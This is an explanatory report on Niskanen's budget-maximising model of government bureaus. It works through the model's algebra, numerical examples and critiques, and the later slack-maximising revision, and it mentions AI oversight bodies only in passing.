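# Niskanen's budget-maximising bureaucrat: the model, its rivals, the evidence, and what it implies for AI oversight bodies

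## Bureaus, sponsors and the question Niskanen asked

The budget-maximising model is an economic theory of how government agencies behave. The American economist William Niskanen set it out in a conference paper, *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), and expanded it into a book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). In the model, the head of an agency seeks the largest budget available, the politicians who fund the agency are badly placed to refuse, and the agency grows larger than would best serve the public. Economists and political scientists have argued over each part of the model for more than half a century, and the argument now extends to public bodies that test, supervise or license advanced AI.

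Niskanen gave the words "bureau" and "sponsor" special meanings, which the later literature has kept. A bureau is a public agency that lives on a lump-sum budget and does not sell its output by the unit. His pure case was the Department of Defense; he treated the Post Office, most universities and most hospitals as mixtures because they charge for some of what they do. A sponsor is the body that grants the budget. Conybeare (1984), in a critique of the model titled *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, points out that the sponsor is ultimately the electorate but in practice is more likely to be another part of government, such as a budget office, a cabinet or a legislative committee.

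### How an agency gets its money

In the United States, work on a federal agency's budget starts about eighteen months before the fiscal year begins. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which works for the President, usually sends out guidance in the spring. An agency's lower offices tend to write their requests first, estimating the cost of continuing their current work for another year and then adding new projects. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Executive Agencies in Budget Development* (2024) describes how their superiors review these requests and hear appeals at each level up to the top. The finished request reaches OMB in September. OMB's *Section 25—Summary of Requirements* (2025) set a deadline of September 8, 2025, for the 2027 fiscal year, which began on October 1, 2026.

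OMB's examiners then review the request, and OMB tells the agency what it may have, a step called passback. The agency can appeal, in some cases to the President directly. The President's budget is due in Congress on the first Monday of February, and agency officials defend their part of it before the appropriations committees. No agency can spend the money until Congress has passed an appropriation, the law that grants it. *The Executive Budget Process Timeline* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) sets out this sequence. An American agency therefore has two sponsors, one after the other, and they do not see the same things, because the President may change the agency's request before it goes to Congress. The Congressional Research Service warns that Congress may then be unable to assess the proposals that OMB removed.

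A sponsor such as Congress gives a bureau a year's money for a year's work. A baker's income depends on how many loaves people buy, and each customer weighs one more loaf against its price. Congress doesn't buy safety inspections or weather forecasts one at a time like this. A memorial essay on Niskanen from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that people who use a public service join the agency in asking for more because their tax bills have no direct link to how much of the service they want. The taxpayers on the other side are too scattered to push back, according to the essay.

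### How much is the right amount?

Suppose that sweeping a small town's streets once costs $50, and that residents value the first sweep in a month at $100, the second at $80, and so on down.

| Sweeps per month | Value of the last sweep | Value of all sweeps | Cost of all sweeps | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $100 | $50 | $50 |
| 2 | $80 | $180 | $100 | $80 |
| 3 | $60 | $240 | $150 | $90 |
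| 4 | $40 | $280 | $200 | $80 |
| 5 | $20 | $300 | $250 | $50 |

Economists call the value of one more sweep its marginal value and the cost of providing it its marginal cost. The town gains from the third sweep, which is worth $60 and costs $50, but would lose from a fourth, which is worth $40 and also costs $50. Three sweeps is therefore the efficient output, the amount at which total value exceeds total cost by the most. If a contractor sold sweeps at $50 each, the town council would buy three and pay $150 for something worth $240. The $90 difference is consumer surplus, which is what an output is worth to those it serves minus what they pay for it.

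If the town now has its own street department, the department can make the council an all-or-nothing offer of five sweeps a month for $300. Five sweeps are worth $300 to the residents, so the council loses nothing by accepting, and at $299 it would gain a dollar. But the $90 of consumer surplus is gone. The town loses $40 of it on the fourth and fifth sweeps, which together cost $100 and are worth $60. The other $50 goes to the department as revenue above its costs. Niskanen argued that any bureau that trades a whole output for a whole budget has this kind of bargaining power, and he credited the insight to a fellow economist, Gordon Tullock.

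### Who knows what it costs

A council that knew the price of a sweep, and could hire someone else, would reject that offer. In *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, the economist David Friedman restates Niskanen's explanation of why sponsors don't. The legislature knows what each level of output is worth to it, but only the bureau knows what each level would cost. So the bureau exaggerates the cost of smaller amounts until they look like a bad deal. The street department would claim that the machine and its crew cost almost as much for three sweeps as for five, say $245 a month, which is more than the $240 that three sweeps are worth to the council. Nobody on the council has ever run a street sweeper, so they would struggle to dispute the figure.

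An agency has this advantage because its staff do the work every day, and often there is no rival supplier whose prices the sponsor could check. Niskanen noted that when a bureau can get more than its costs, its record of budgets and outputs may show an analyst only what the bureau thought the sponsor would pay. To find the true cost, the analyst has to work it out from production methods and the prices of labour and materials, which takes a lot of work. The bureau may not know its lowest possible cost either, since a bureau in this position has no incentive "to either know or reveal" it.

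Sponsors do ask bureaus about their costs. OMB's *Section 51—Basic Justification Materials* (2025) tells American agencies to compare the marginal benefits and marginal costs of any extra money, and says OMB may also want unit costs and workload analyses. These are the right numbers to ask for, but the agency supplies them. Two other demands in the same instructions probably give OMB more leverage. Agencies must take into account outside evaluations, favourable or not, and OMB may ask them to discuss what would happen at other levels of funding. A sponsor that gets an honest answer about other funding levels no longer faces an all-or-nothing offer.

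### What people believed before 1968

For much of the twentieth century, the standard picture of the official came from the German sociologist Max Weber. Weber's official holds a fixed place in a hierarchy, applies written rules impartially, and works for a salary and a career. In Conybeare's summary, Weber assumed that people in a rationally structured organisation would behave sensibly. Sociologists such as Robert Merton and Peter Blau attacked that assumption in the 1940s and 1950s, because what is best for an organisation may not be best for the individual official. Niskanen thought that scholars of practical administration had not absorbed this point. He complained that they went on designing structures and information systems for "bureaucrats who, for whatever reason, want to be efficient."

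The best-known attack on the older picture was *Parkinson's Law*, a satirical essay in *The Economist* by the historian C. Northcote Parkinson (1955). In the essay, an official who feels overworked could resign or share the job with a colleague, but the colleague would become a rival for promotion. He therefore asks for two subordinates, who in time ask for two each. Seven people now do what one did before, and all are busy because they spend the day sending each other drafts. Parkinson also cited the Royal Navy, where the number of large warships fell from 62 to 20 between 1914 and 1928 while the number of Admiralty officials rose from 2,000 to 3,569. The Colonial Office grew from 372 officials in 1935 to 1,661 in 1954, even though colonies were leaving the empire by then.

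Two hand-picked departments are too little evidence for a law, and Parkinson's mock-scientific formula shows that he was not entirely serious. Within weeks a member of parliament asked the Chancellor of the Exchequer, R. A. Butler, whether he had heard of the new theory. Butler joked that it was inconsistent with Newton's law that what goes up must come down, but he also said that the non-industrial civil service had shrunk by some 50,000 since October 1951 (Hansard, 1955), which contradicts a law of inevitable growth. More importantly for this report, Parkinson's officials ask for staff and get them, but he says almost nothing about who agrees to pay, beyond remarking that politicians and taxpayers take a growing staff as a sign of growing work.

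Two economists studied bureaucracy seriously in the 1960s. Tullock, a former diplomat, published *The Politics of Bureaucracy* in 1965. He described an agency as a hierarchy of ambitious people who win promotion by pleasing their immediate superiors, and he argued that orders and information become distorted as they pass through it. Anthony Downs followed in 1967 with *Inside Bureaucracy*, in which officials have mixed motives. The wish for a bigger budget is only one of them, and it is strongest in an agency's early years.

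Tullock and Downs were early figures in public choice, which applies the methods of economics to politics. Its practitioners assume that voters, politicians and officials pursue their own aims, much as buyers and sellers do, and work out what happens when they interact under a given set of rules. James Buchanan, who co-founded the field with Tullock and won the 1986 Nobel prize in economics, called it "politics without romance".

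### Niskanen's question

Niskanen came to the subject as someone who had worked on checking budgets. He trained at Chicago, joined the RAND Corporation as a defence analyst in 1957, and then worked in the Pentagon as one of the young analysts Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, brought in to examine military programmes. He wrote the 1968 paper while at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that serves the Pentagon. Later he was a senior official at OMB, a member of President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers from 1981 to 1985, and chairman of the Cato Institute from 1985 to 2008.

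Economists could derive a firm's output and price from the assumption that its owners maximise profit, but they had no similar theory for agencies. Niskanen asked, "What do bureaucrats maximize and under what external conditions?" He also asked what output, budget and loss or gain to the public would follow. He answered that bureaucrats maximise the total budget, meaning all the money a bureau receives in a period. Tullock and Downs had described officials' motives in more detail. Niskanen advanced on their work by assuming a single aim, modelling the bureau's dealings with a sponsor, and calculating the result.

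The timing helped Niskanen's model. Kiewiet (1991) recalls in *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes* that by the 1970s the public sector accounted for more than half of national product in many Western democracies, and public choice theorists were alarmed. Thomas Borcherding, one of those theorists, estimated in 1977 that rising public demand explained only about half of the growth. Self-interested officials were an obvious possible explanation for the rest, but the unexplained half is not itself evidence that they caused it. Niskanen concluded in his 1971 book that most bureaus are too large and grow too fast. Conybeare accepts only that the model addresses size. By itself it predicts how high spending will be, and it explains growth only if one also assumes that officials' power has been increasing.

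### Wanting, getting and the result

Niskanen's conclusion, often shortened to "bureaucrats maximise their budgets", combines three claims: officials want larger budgets, they have the power to get them, and the result is too much output or too much waste. The textbook chapter *Inefficiency of Bureaucracy* (2003) separates the first two. It assumes that the bureau chief wants a large budget, and it attributes her ability to get one to politicians, who have little incentive to promote efficiency and little ability to tell whether a given budget is too high.

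The easiest of the three claims to believe is that officials want bigger budgets. Niskanen argued that salary, reputation and power all rise with the budget, but so does the ability to make changes, so an official who cares mainly about the public good will also ask for more money. If that is right, finding that officials are public-spirited does not refute him. It also means that wanting more money is weak evidence of harm, since the head of an underfunded agency would want it too.

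Whether a bureau can get the money it wants depends on the sponsor as much as on the bureau. The political scientists Miller and Moe observed in the 1980s that the elected politicians who were profiting from public anger at bureaucracy had themselves created, funded and overseen the agencies. Passback exists so that OMB can refuse budget requests. If a sponsor can bargain as hard as the bureau, the rest of the theory changes, even when officials want money as much as Niskanen supposed. Casas-Pardo and Puchades-Navarro (2001), in *A Critical Comment on Niskanen's Model*, treat the bureau and sponsor as a single seller facing a single buyer, and find that this relationship never leads to oversupply. Conybeare likewise accepts that officials try to maximise budgets and denies only that they can extract the full value of each unit from the sponsor. If they can't, a bureau may even produce less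 than a private industry would.

The result can be excess output or wasted money, and the two call for different remedies. The town in the street-sweeping example had both, with two sweeps too many and $50 that bought nothing. But the department could instead have offered three sweeps for $240. That would have been the right number of sweeps, but the whole $90 of surplus would have gone to the department. An audit of the accounts would have revealed the overpayment, but a count of the sweeps would not.

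Evidence on one of these claims may therefore say little about the others. Asking officials whether they would like more money tests only whether they want it. Records of what agencies requested and what legislatures granted are evidence about agencies' power, though an agency that expects a cut can pad its request. Niskanen proposed testing the result by comparing public hospitals with private ones, or the Social Security Administration with insurance companies. Even if the public body clearly cost more, that would not show whether its managers had sought a larger budget or merely had no reason to economise.

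## Niskanen's case that bureaus grow too large

Niskanen derived his conclusion that bureaus grow too large from a few assumptions and about a page of algebra. Nearly all of the derivation is in his 1968 paper. His 1971 book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*, extended the argument and made it famous. Miller and Moe, who criticised it, still called it the most influential work behind the belief that bureaucracy is a root cause of overextended government. In the book's opening chapter, Niskanen estimated that around one-sixth of American national income originated in bureaus.

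### What the model assumes

Spelled out, the model needs five assumptions:

- The head of the bureau seeks the largest total budget available.
- The things a head might personally want all rise with that budget.
- The bureau makes the sponsor an all-or-nothing offer.
- Only the bureau is in a position to know what each level of output would cost. The 1968 paper leaves this mostly implicit, remarking that a cost analyst should expect no help from the bureau.
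- The budget must at least cover the lowest cost of producing the promised output.

Niskanen listed seven things that the head of a bureau might want: salary, the perquisites of office, public reputation, power, patronage (jobs and favours to hand out), ease of managing the bureau and ease of making changes. In 1968 he contended that all seven increase with the budget. In his 1971 book he added the bureau's output to the list. He kept the two "ease" items but no longer claimed that they rise with the budget, which was sensible because a bigger organisation is usually harder to run and to change. He also limited the head's aim to budgets "during their tenure" (quoted in Conybeare), so a head in this model has no reason to care what happens to the bureau after leaving.

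### Why a head would want the largest budget

Niskanen thought a theory that ignored officials' own preferences would be relevant "only in the most rigidly authoritarian environments", because elsewhere people choose their jobs and can leave them. He treated officials as budget maximisers because he wanted an assumption that, like profit-seeking in the theory of the firm, was simple enough to calculate with and close enough to the truth to give useful predictions. He did not claim that officials think only about their budgets.

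Niskanen's best argument is still that public-spirited officials want bigger budgets too. An official who runs a vaccination programme to save children's lives needs nurses, refrigerators and vans, and she can get them only through her budget.

This argument explains why officials ask for more better than it explains when they would stop. An official who cared about the public as a whole would stop expanding the bureau at its efficient size, the point beyond which another dollar would do more good elsewhere. Public-spirited officials would produce an oversized bureau only if they valued its work above whatever else the money could buy. That is plausible for many agencies, since people tend to join the ones whose work they believe in, but such devotion to a particular mission does not follow from a general wish to do good.

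In 1968 Niskanen linked the public-spirited official's motives to the budget through "ease of making changes". His 1971 book dropped that link but added output to the list, which largely makes up for the loss, because an official who wants more vaccinations still wants the money to pay for them.

The book also argued that a bureau head who never asked for a larger budget might not last in the job, whatever her private views. She needs willing subordinates, and promotions come faster in a growing bureau. She also needs the approval of a sponsor that relies on the bureau to propose new programmes. Walker (1995), in the doctoral thesis *Developing a Test of Economic Theories of Bureaucracy*, describes the book's case as resting on both rationality and the desire for survival.

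The only evidence in Niskanen's 1968 paper is a remark that the most distinguished public servants of recent years, whom he did not name, had substantially increased their bureaus' budgets. This shows little about what the officials wanted, because public spending was rising generally in those years and a sponsor may give more money to a bureau head who is already doing well. Niskanen later changed the model so that bureaucrats maximise their discretionary budget rather than their total budget, as The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013) describes.

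### From the assumptions to an output

Let Q be the number of units that the bureau produces in a year. The sponsor values one more unit at

V = a − bQ

so a is roughly what the first unit is worth, and b is how much the value drops with each further unit. Faced with an all-or-nothing offer, the sponsor will pay at most what all the units together are worth to it. Adding up the value of every unit from zero to Q gives the largest budget it will grant:

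B = aQ − bQ²/2

The least that the bureau can spend on the same output is

TC = cQ + dQ²

Here c is the cost per unit when output is very small. The average cost per unit rises by d with each extra unit, because a growing bureau has to pay more for staff and materials.

The budget goes on rising as long as one more unit is worth anything at all to the sponsor. A head with no other limit would therefore expand until V reached zero, which happens at

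Q = a/b

A bureau in this position is demand-constrained. The street department in the first section is an example, because a sixth sweep would have been worth nothing to the town.

Often, though, the budget at that output would not cover the costs. The head must then stop earlier, at the point where B equals TC. Dividing both by Q gives a − bQ/2 = c + dQ, and rearranging gives

Q = 2(a − c)/(b + 2d)

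A bureau that stops here is budget-constrained. Every bureau produces the smaller of the two quantities. Setting them equal shows where a bureau passes from one condition to the other:

a = 2bc/(b − 2d)

Costs limit the bureau when a is below this figure, and the sponsor's demand limits it when a is above it. If b is no larger than 2d, costs rise so steeply that the bureau is budget-constrained however high demand is.

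The notation in the 1971 book differs from that in the 1968 paper, but the economics is the same. As Walker sets out, Niskanen writes the budget in the book as aQ − bQ², so its b is half the b of the paper.

### Niskanen's example

Niskanen compared a bureau with private suppliers that face the same demand and costs. He set a at 200, b at 1, c at 75 and d at 0.25. The figures in his results can be read as dollars.

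| | Private monopoly | Competitive industry | Bureau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 50 | 100 | 166.7 |
| Total paid by buyers or sponsor | $7,500 | $10,000 | $19,444 |
| Total cost | $4,375 | $10,000 | $19,444 |
| Profit | $3,125 | $0 | $0 |
| Consumer surplus | $1,250 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Factor surplus | $312.50 | $1,250 | $3,472 |

Factor surplus is what staff and suppliers receive above the least they would have accepted. Firms in a competitive industry expand until the price falls to the cost of supply, which here happens at the efficient output of 100 units and a price of $100. A monopoly limits output to 50 units so that it can charge $150.

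The bureau makes two-thirds more than the competitive industry. The first 100 units are worth $15,000 to the sponsor and cost $10,000, leaving $5,000 of consumer surplus. The next 66.7 units are worth $4,444 but cost $9,444. The bureau covers this $5,000 shortfall with the surplus from the first 100 units, and it can't expand further because no surplus is left to cover additional losses.

At that point the sponsor values the last unit at $33.33, but producing it adds $158.33 to the bureau's costs. Part of that increase comes from the higher rate the bureau must now pay all its suppliers, but the labour and materials for the last unit alone cost $116.67.

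This bureau's budget exactly covers the lowest possible cost of its output, so, as Niskanen stressed, a cost-effectiveness study would find no waste. The loss comes from producing things that are worth less than they cost. To find it, reviewers would have to estimate the value of the last two-fifths of the output, which they do not normally do in an efficiency review.

The staff and suppliers do gain, with a surplus nearly three times what it would be under competition. Niskanen expected them to be the bureau's most reliable supporters, along with the bureau itself. He thought this explained why legislatures that mainly represent such interests prefer to provide services through bureaus. If the bureau is such a dominant buyer that it can pay each supplier the bare minimum, output rises to 200, on a budget of $20,000, and nobody is left with any surplus.

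### What happens when demand rises

With these cost figures the switch comes at a = 300. Raising a and leaving everything else alone gives the following results.

| Value of a | Competitive output | Bureau's output | Budget | Least cost | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 166.7 | $19,444 | $19,444 | $0 |
| 300 | 180 | 300 | $45,000 | $45,000 | $0 |
| 400 | 260 | 400 | $80,000 | $70,000 | $10,000 |
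| 500 | 340 | 500 | $125,000 | $100,000 | $25,000 |

At a = 400, the formula for a budget-constrained bureau gives an output of 433 units, but the sponsor has no use for more than 400. The bureau therefore offers 400 and receives a budget equal to their full value to the sponsor, $80,000. It could have produced them for $70,000, so an eighth of the budget is fat. At a = 500, the share rises to a fifth. Such a bureau is wasteful, and it is also too large because it still produces far more than the competitive output.

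Niskanen did not specify in his first model where the $10,000 goes. A head who maximises the total budget has no interest in saving that money and no use for it once the budget is secure, so it presumably goes on slack schedules, surplus staff and expensive equipment. Later writers took this omission as their starting point.

### Where "twice the size" comes from

The model's well-known prediction that a bureau produces twice as much as a competitive industry holds exactly only when the cost per unit is constant (d = 0) and the bureau is budget-constrained. In that case, a competitive industry expands until value equals cost, at Q = (a − c)/b, and the bureau produces 2(a − c)/b.

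On a graph, the value of each successive unit is a falling straight line and the constant unit cost is a flat one. The gap between them forms a triangle of gain up to the competitive output, where the lines cross. The gap then widens at the same rate as it narrowed, forming a triangle of loss. The bureau can expand until the loss equals the gain, and because the triangles have the same shape, this happens at exactly twice the competitive output. If a is 200, b is 1 and each unit costs $120, the competitive industry makes 80 units and the bureau makes 160.

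When costs rise with output, losses mount faster and the bureau stops sooner. The ratio of its output to the competitive industry's is then 2(b + d)/(b + 2d), which is 1.67 in Niskanen's example and falls towards 1 as costs rise more steeply. A demand-constrained bureau with constant costs also produces less than double the industry's output. Niskanen wrote "up to twice", and he applied it to growth as well as size. If a rises by 10 in his example, the industry grows by 8 units and the bureau by 13.3.

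### Further predictions

A bureau's budget depends on how much the sponsor thinks its output is worth, so its head has good reason to try to raise that valuation. Suppose a campaign adds one dollar to the value the sponsor places on every unit. In Niskanen's example, the budget rises by about $212 for the bureau with *a* = 200 and by about $400 for the bureau with *a* = 400, even though the second bureau already has more money than it needs. Niskanen expected officials to spend much of their time on promotion, with help from their suppliers.

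He also expected bureaus to promote their output as a public "need" or a military "requirement" to be met whatever the cost. This makes the demand line steeper: the sponsor values the first units very highly, and its belief that it must have them leaves it in a very poor position to bargain. Niskanen varied the slope while holding the competitive output at 100 units. If a is 500 and b is 4, the bureau produces only 125 units, fewer than the 166.7 of his main example, but its budget is $31,250 and the minimum cost of producing them is about $13,300, so more than half the budget is waste.

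Competition has the opposite effect. If other bureaus offer a close substitute, the sponsor will pay little more for the first unit than for the hundredth, so the demand line is nearly flat. At the flattest slope Niskanen tried, the bureau makes 120 units at $105 each, compared with the industry's 100 units at $100 each. He therefore predicted that bureaus would resist new entrants and welcome mergers with agencies that do similar work. Reformers who merge agencies to remove duplication would be helping the bureaus. The restrictions on creating new bureaus and the enthusiasm for consolidating old ones seemed to Niskanen "diabolically designed to reduce the competition among bureaus".

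Tullock had been puzzled that bureaus try hard to save money and also waste huge amounts of it. Niskanen answered that a bureau producing a single output does one or the other, depending on what limits it. A budget-constrained bureau can turn any saving into more output, and the sponsor will pay something for that. For a demand-constrained bureau, a saving changes neither the output nor the budget. He expected new bureaus, and bureaus whose costs have just risen, to be very careful with money, while old bureaus and those enjoying a surge in demand "couldn't care less". A department with many products could do both at once, economising on one programme while making sure that another uses up everything the sponsor will pay.

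However, the incentive to save fades well before the bureau reaches the switch. When a is 200, cutting c from 150 to 125 raises the budget from about $11,100 to $15,000. Cutting it from 75 to 50 raises output from 166.7 to 200 but adds only about $560 to a budget of more than $19,000. A head who cared only about the budget would have little reason to make the second cut, but one who also cared about output, as the 1971 list allows, would have more.

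In his 1971 book, Niskanen also concluded that bureaus use too much capital. His 1968 paper cites early work by Louis De Alessi suggesting the same. As Conybeare explains the argument, an official who wants to maximise current spending will prefer methods that cost a lot to set up and less to run, because the large outlay falls within her own tenure and the savings go to her successors.

### Which assumption produces which result

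Conybeare noticed an inconsistency in Niskanen's comparison with private monopoly. Niskanen allowed the bureau to charge the full value of every unit but made the monopolist sell at a single price. If a bureau can make an all-or-nothing offer, a private monopolist might make one too. Working through each combination of supplier's goal and payment method, using Niskanen's own demand and cost figures, separates the effects of the two.

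| What the supplier maximises | How the buyer pays | Output if a = 200 | Output if a = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | One price per unit | 50 | 130 |
| Profit | All-or-nothing offer | 83.3 | 216.7 |
| Budget | One price per unit | 100 | 200 |
| Budget | All-or-nothing offer | 166.7 | 400 |
| *Efficient output* | | *100* | *260* |

A bureau produces too much only if it both seeks a larger budget and can make an all-or-nothing offer. A profit-seeker with the same bargaining power would take all the consumer surplus but keep it, rather than spend it on units that cost more than they are worth. A budget-seeker who had to accept a price per unit would have no surplus to spend on those units.

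A sponsor could plausibly pay a budget-seeking bureau by the unit. Conybeare takes the idea from the economist Earl Thompson, who pointed out in 1973 that a sponsor needs to know only its own demand to pay this way. The sponsor can let the bureau choose any output and then pay, for every unit, what the last one is worth to it. If the bureau offered 166.7 units, the sponsor would pay $33.33 for each, or about $5,600 in all, but the units would cost $19,444 to produce. To cover its costs, the bureau would have to cut its offer to 100 units, which is the efficient amount. If a were 400, the bureau would choose 200 units, which is less than the efficient amount.

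This is the most damaging objection to the model on its own terms, because it leaves the official's motives and the secrecy about costs as Niskanen described them. But it requires a sponsor that can count units of output and is willing to let the bureau go short. A legislature can count vaccinations, but it would have trouble counting units of national defence.

Secrecy about costs matters most when demand is high. When a is 400, it hides the $10,000 of waste. A budget-constrained bureau has no waste to hide but, like the street department, it still depends on the sponsor not knowing how little a smaller output would cost.

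The rule that the budget must cover costs benefits the public. Without it, the bureau in Niskanen's main example would expand its output to 200 units, and someone would have to cover a loss of $5,000. The straight lines and rising costs in the example affect how large the excess is, but not whether there is one.

### How Niskanen proposed to test it

"These are serious charges," Niskanen wrote, and he admitted that critical tests would be hard to devise. Besides hospitals and insurance, he suggested comparing public and private organisations that gather statistics, keep order or collect rubbish. He foresaw two difficulties. First, some private organisations behave partly like bureaus. Second, where private firms could take over the work, the public agency already faces competition, so under the model it should behave relatively well. This makes the bureaus that are easiest to test the least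 likely to show the effect.

The Department of Defense has no private counterpart, and Niskanen thought testing such bureaus was probably more important than testing those that have one. He proposed comparing each one with itself at different dates, or with bureaus doing similar work in another jurisdiction.

Comparing unit costs, the most natural test, would also miss the model's main claim, that bureaus produce too much. If costs per unit are constant, a budget-constrained bureau produces each unit as cheaply as a competitive industry does, but it produces twice as many. A researcher who found equal costs might conclude that the bureau was efficient even though half of its output was excess. A proper test has to estimate how much output the public would want at its true cost, which is much harder to observe than a price. In *A Reassessment*, written more than two decades after the book,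 Niskanen quotes the book's preface, where he wrote that only time and practical testing would show what the theory was worth.

### Three remedies

The economist Ludwig von Mises argued in *Bureaucracy* (1944) that nobody could improve the way bureaus perform or meaningfully compare them with firms. He saw smaller government as the only cure. Niskanen respected the book's insights but thought this conclusion too rigid. If bureaus are oversized because of how they get their money and what their heads gain from it, a government could change those things and keep the services. In 1968 he made three proposals, conditional on the theory passing its tests.

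Niskanen found competition among bureaus the most interesting remedy. Governments would encourage new bureaus and let existing ones take on each other's work. A kind of antitrust rule would stop bureaus from dividing up the field or dominating a product, and the legislature would move work to those that performed well. The outcome would look untidy because bureaus, like large companies, would supply services with no obvious connection to one another. Competition weakens a bureau's all-or-nothing offer because the sponsor can refuse it and turn to another bureau.

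Another proposal was to pay senior officials for saving money. For a given set of outputs, the salaries of the top 5 percent of a bureau's staff might fall as its budget rose. Politicians would still decide how much to produce. Niskanen thought such a scheme might also attract better managers. It targets the official's motive directly, but would not stop overproduction by itself. If the legislature went on ordering 166.7 units, well-paid managers would supply them at the lowest cost, as the bureau in his main example already does. The gain would have to come later, once the bureau reported its costs honestly and the legislature could see that it was ordering too much.

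Finally, government could keep paying for services but buy them from private, profit-seeking firms. The bureaucracy would shrink to little more than the agencies that write and review the contracts. With several firms competing, output in the example would fall from 166.7 units to 100, and the public would regain its $5,000 of surplus. Even a single private monopolist would leave society better off than the bureau on Niskanen's figures. Profit and the two kinds of surplus would total about 75 percent of what competition yields, against about 55 percent for the bureau. But most of that 75 percent is the monopolist's profit, and a contracting agency that knew no more about costs than the old sponsor did could lose the remaining consumer surplus too.

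Niskanen acknowledged that both incentive pay and contracting require better measures of output than governments had. He did not regard this as a special drawback, since he thought that any way of organising public services would need better measures to become more efficient. Such measures are not hard to imagine for a bureau that delivers letters or collects rubbish, but they are much harder to find for one whose job is preventing war.

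## The revised view that officials seek spare money rather than size

The bureau in Niskanen's main example receives $19,444 and needs all of it to produce the 166.7 units it promised. Its head runs a large organisation, but she can't hire an extra assistant, improve the offices or start a favourite project without falling short on output. In *Toward a General Theory of Managerial Discretion* (1974), the Quebec economists Migué and Bélanger objected that if officials value a budget for what it lets them have, they should care about the money left over once they have paid for the promised output. This discretionary budget, or slack, is the total budget minus the least cost of producing the output.

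Most American agencies have to return unspent money to the Treasury when the fiscal year ends on September 30, so an agency head with money left over must spend it or hide it. Khalil, Kim and Lawarrée (2013), in *Contracts Offered by Bureaucrats*, cite a 2005 audit by the Defense Department's inspector general. The auditors selected 75 purchases scheduled for the end of the 2004 fiscal year and judged 74 hastily planned or improperly funded. The department had also put $2 billion of unspent money in an account meant for information technology, apparently to hide it from Congress. A rushed purchase can still be useful, so the audit is better evidence that the department had spare money in September than that anyone had sought it.

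### The example again, with a head who wants slack

With the demand and cost lines of the previous section, slack is

B − TC = (a − c)Q − (b/2 + d)Q²

and it is largest at

Q = (a − c)/(b + 2d)

This is exactly half the output of Niskanen's budget-constrained bureau. His figures (a = 200, b = 1, c = 75, d = 0.25) give the following results.

| | Head seeks the largest budget | Head seeks the most slack |
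|---|---|---|
| Output | 166.7 | 83.3 |
| Budget | $19,444 | $13,194 |
| Least cost | $19,444 | $7,986 |
| Slack | $0 | $5,208 |

The head gains $5,208 to spend as she likes by accepting a budget about a third smaller. The sponsor gains nothing from the change, because it still pays the full value of what it receives. The profit-seeking supplier in the previous section chose the same output of 83.3 units when it could make an all-or-nothing offer. Slack is a bureau's equivalent of profit, except that nobody may keep it as personal income.

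The efficient output in this example is 100 units, but the slack-seeking bureau stops at 83.3 because buying more inputs pushes up their price. At that point, the labour and materials for one more unit cost about $96, and buying them raises what the bureau pays for all its other inputs by about $21. The total of $117 equals what the sponsor would pay for that unit, so the head has no reason to produce more. The $21 is not a cost to the public as a whole, since the bureau's suppliers receive it.

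If the cost per unit is constant, the bureau has no such reason to hold back. When each unit costs $120, it makes 80 units, just as a competitive industry would, but it gets $12,800 for work that costs $9,600. The output is efficient, and the only problem for the public is that it pays $3,200 more than the work costs.

### Officials who want both

Most officials presumably want some of each. A head who values both output and slack can be represented by

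U = Q^β (B − TC)^γ

where U is her satisfaction. The exponent β measures how much she cares about output: 1 percent more output raises U by about β percent. The exponent γ does the same for slack. Only the ratio between them affects her choice. If she can make an all-or-nothing offer, she will choose

Q = [2(β + γ)/(β + 2γ)] × (a − c)/(b + 2d)

The second fraction is the slack-maximising output. The part in square brackets multiplies it by a number that ranges from 1, for a head who cares only about slack, to 2, for one who cares only about output.

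| What the head values | Output | Budget | Slack | Slack as share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack only (β = 0) | 83.3 | $13,194 | $5,208 | 39% |
| Both equally (β = γ) | 111.1 | $16,049 | $4,630 | 29% |
| Output three times as much (β = 3γ) | 133.3 | $17,778 | $3,333 | 19% |
| Output only (γ = 0) | 166.7 | $19,444 | $0 | 0% |

A head who starts at the slack-maximising output of 83.3 units gives up only $208 of slack by expanding to the efficient 100. She will expand that far if β is half of γ. If she values output and slack equally, she goes past 100, and her bureau is then both too large and wasteful. In the original model, a bureau had both faults only when demand was very high.

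### What Niskanen conceded and what he kept

Niskanen already doubted one result of his model. In the most common case, its bureaus produced too much but did so without waste, which did not match what he had seen in government. David Weimer, a former student, recalls in an obituary of Niskanen for The Monkey Cage that this doubt became clear in a seminar Niskanen led.

Niskanen's first published response to Migué and Bélanger, in 1974, missed the importance of their argument, and he apologised for this in a footnote the next year. In *Bureaucrats and Politicians* (1975), he accepted that officials value slack as well as output. He also accepted Earl Thompson's criticism that it was implausible for bureaus to be perfectly efficient until extra output became worthless and wasteful only after that.

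Niskanen thought that Migué and Bélanger had still not explained why officials would want either output or slack. So he began with an official who wants income and perquisites, such as free time, comfortable surroundings and other people's respect. How much she gets of each depends on her bureau's output and slack, under rules that the sponsor sets. This gives the formula above, but β and γ now reflect the rules as well as her tastes. A sponsor could therefore change what officials try to maximise by changing how it pays and promotes them. Unlike a company's managers, who can receive part of its profit as pay, a civil servant has to take slack as perquisites, which include not having to make her staff work hard.

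The 1975 paper also explains why subordinates rarely tell the sponsor what things really cost. The head can share the perquisites with the people best placed to inform on her. Anyone who informed would then risk a comfortable position for a small chance of better pay.

Competition limits slack in this version too. Suppose the sponsor in the main example can buy the same units elsewhere for $100 each. A slack-seeking bureau can then charge no more than $100 per unit, and its best choice is to supply 50 units for $5,000 at a cost of $4,375. Its slack is 14 percent of its costs, compared with 65 percent when it has no rival.

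Niskanen had treated the sponsor as passive. He now drew on Albert Breton and Ronald Wintrobe, who argued in 1975 that sponsors monitor bureaus until further monitoring costs more than it saves. He added that sponsors are likely to monitor too little, because a member of the House of Representatives whose district pays 1/435 of federal taxes brings that district only 1/435 of any saving, while time spent on local favours wins votes directly. In his simple model, this makes the excess cost of public services about 21 times what it would be if the district kept the whole saving. He thought the real effect was smaller, because party leaders give members some reason to monitor bureaus.

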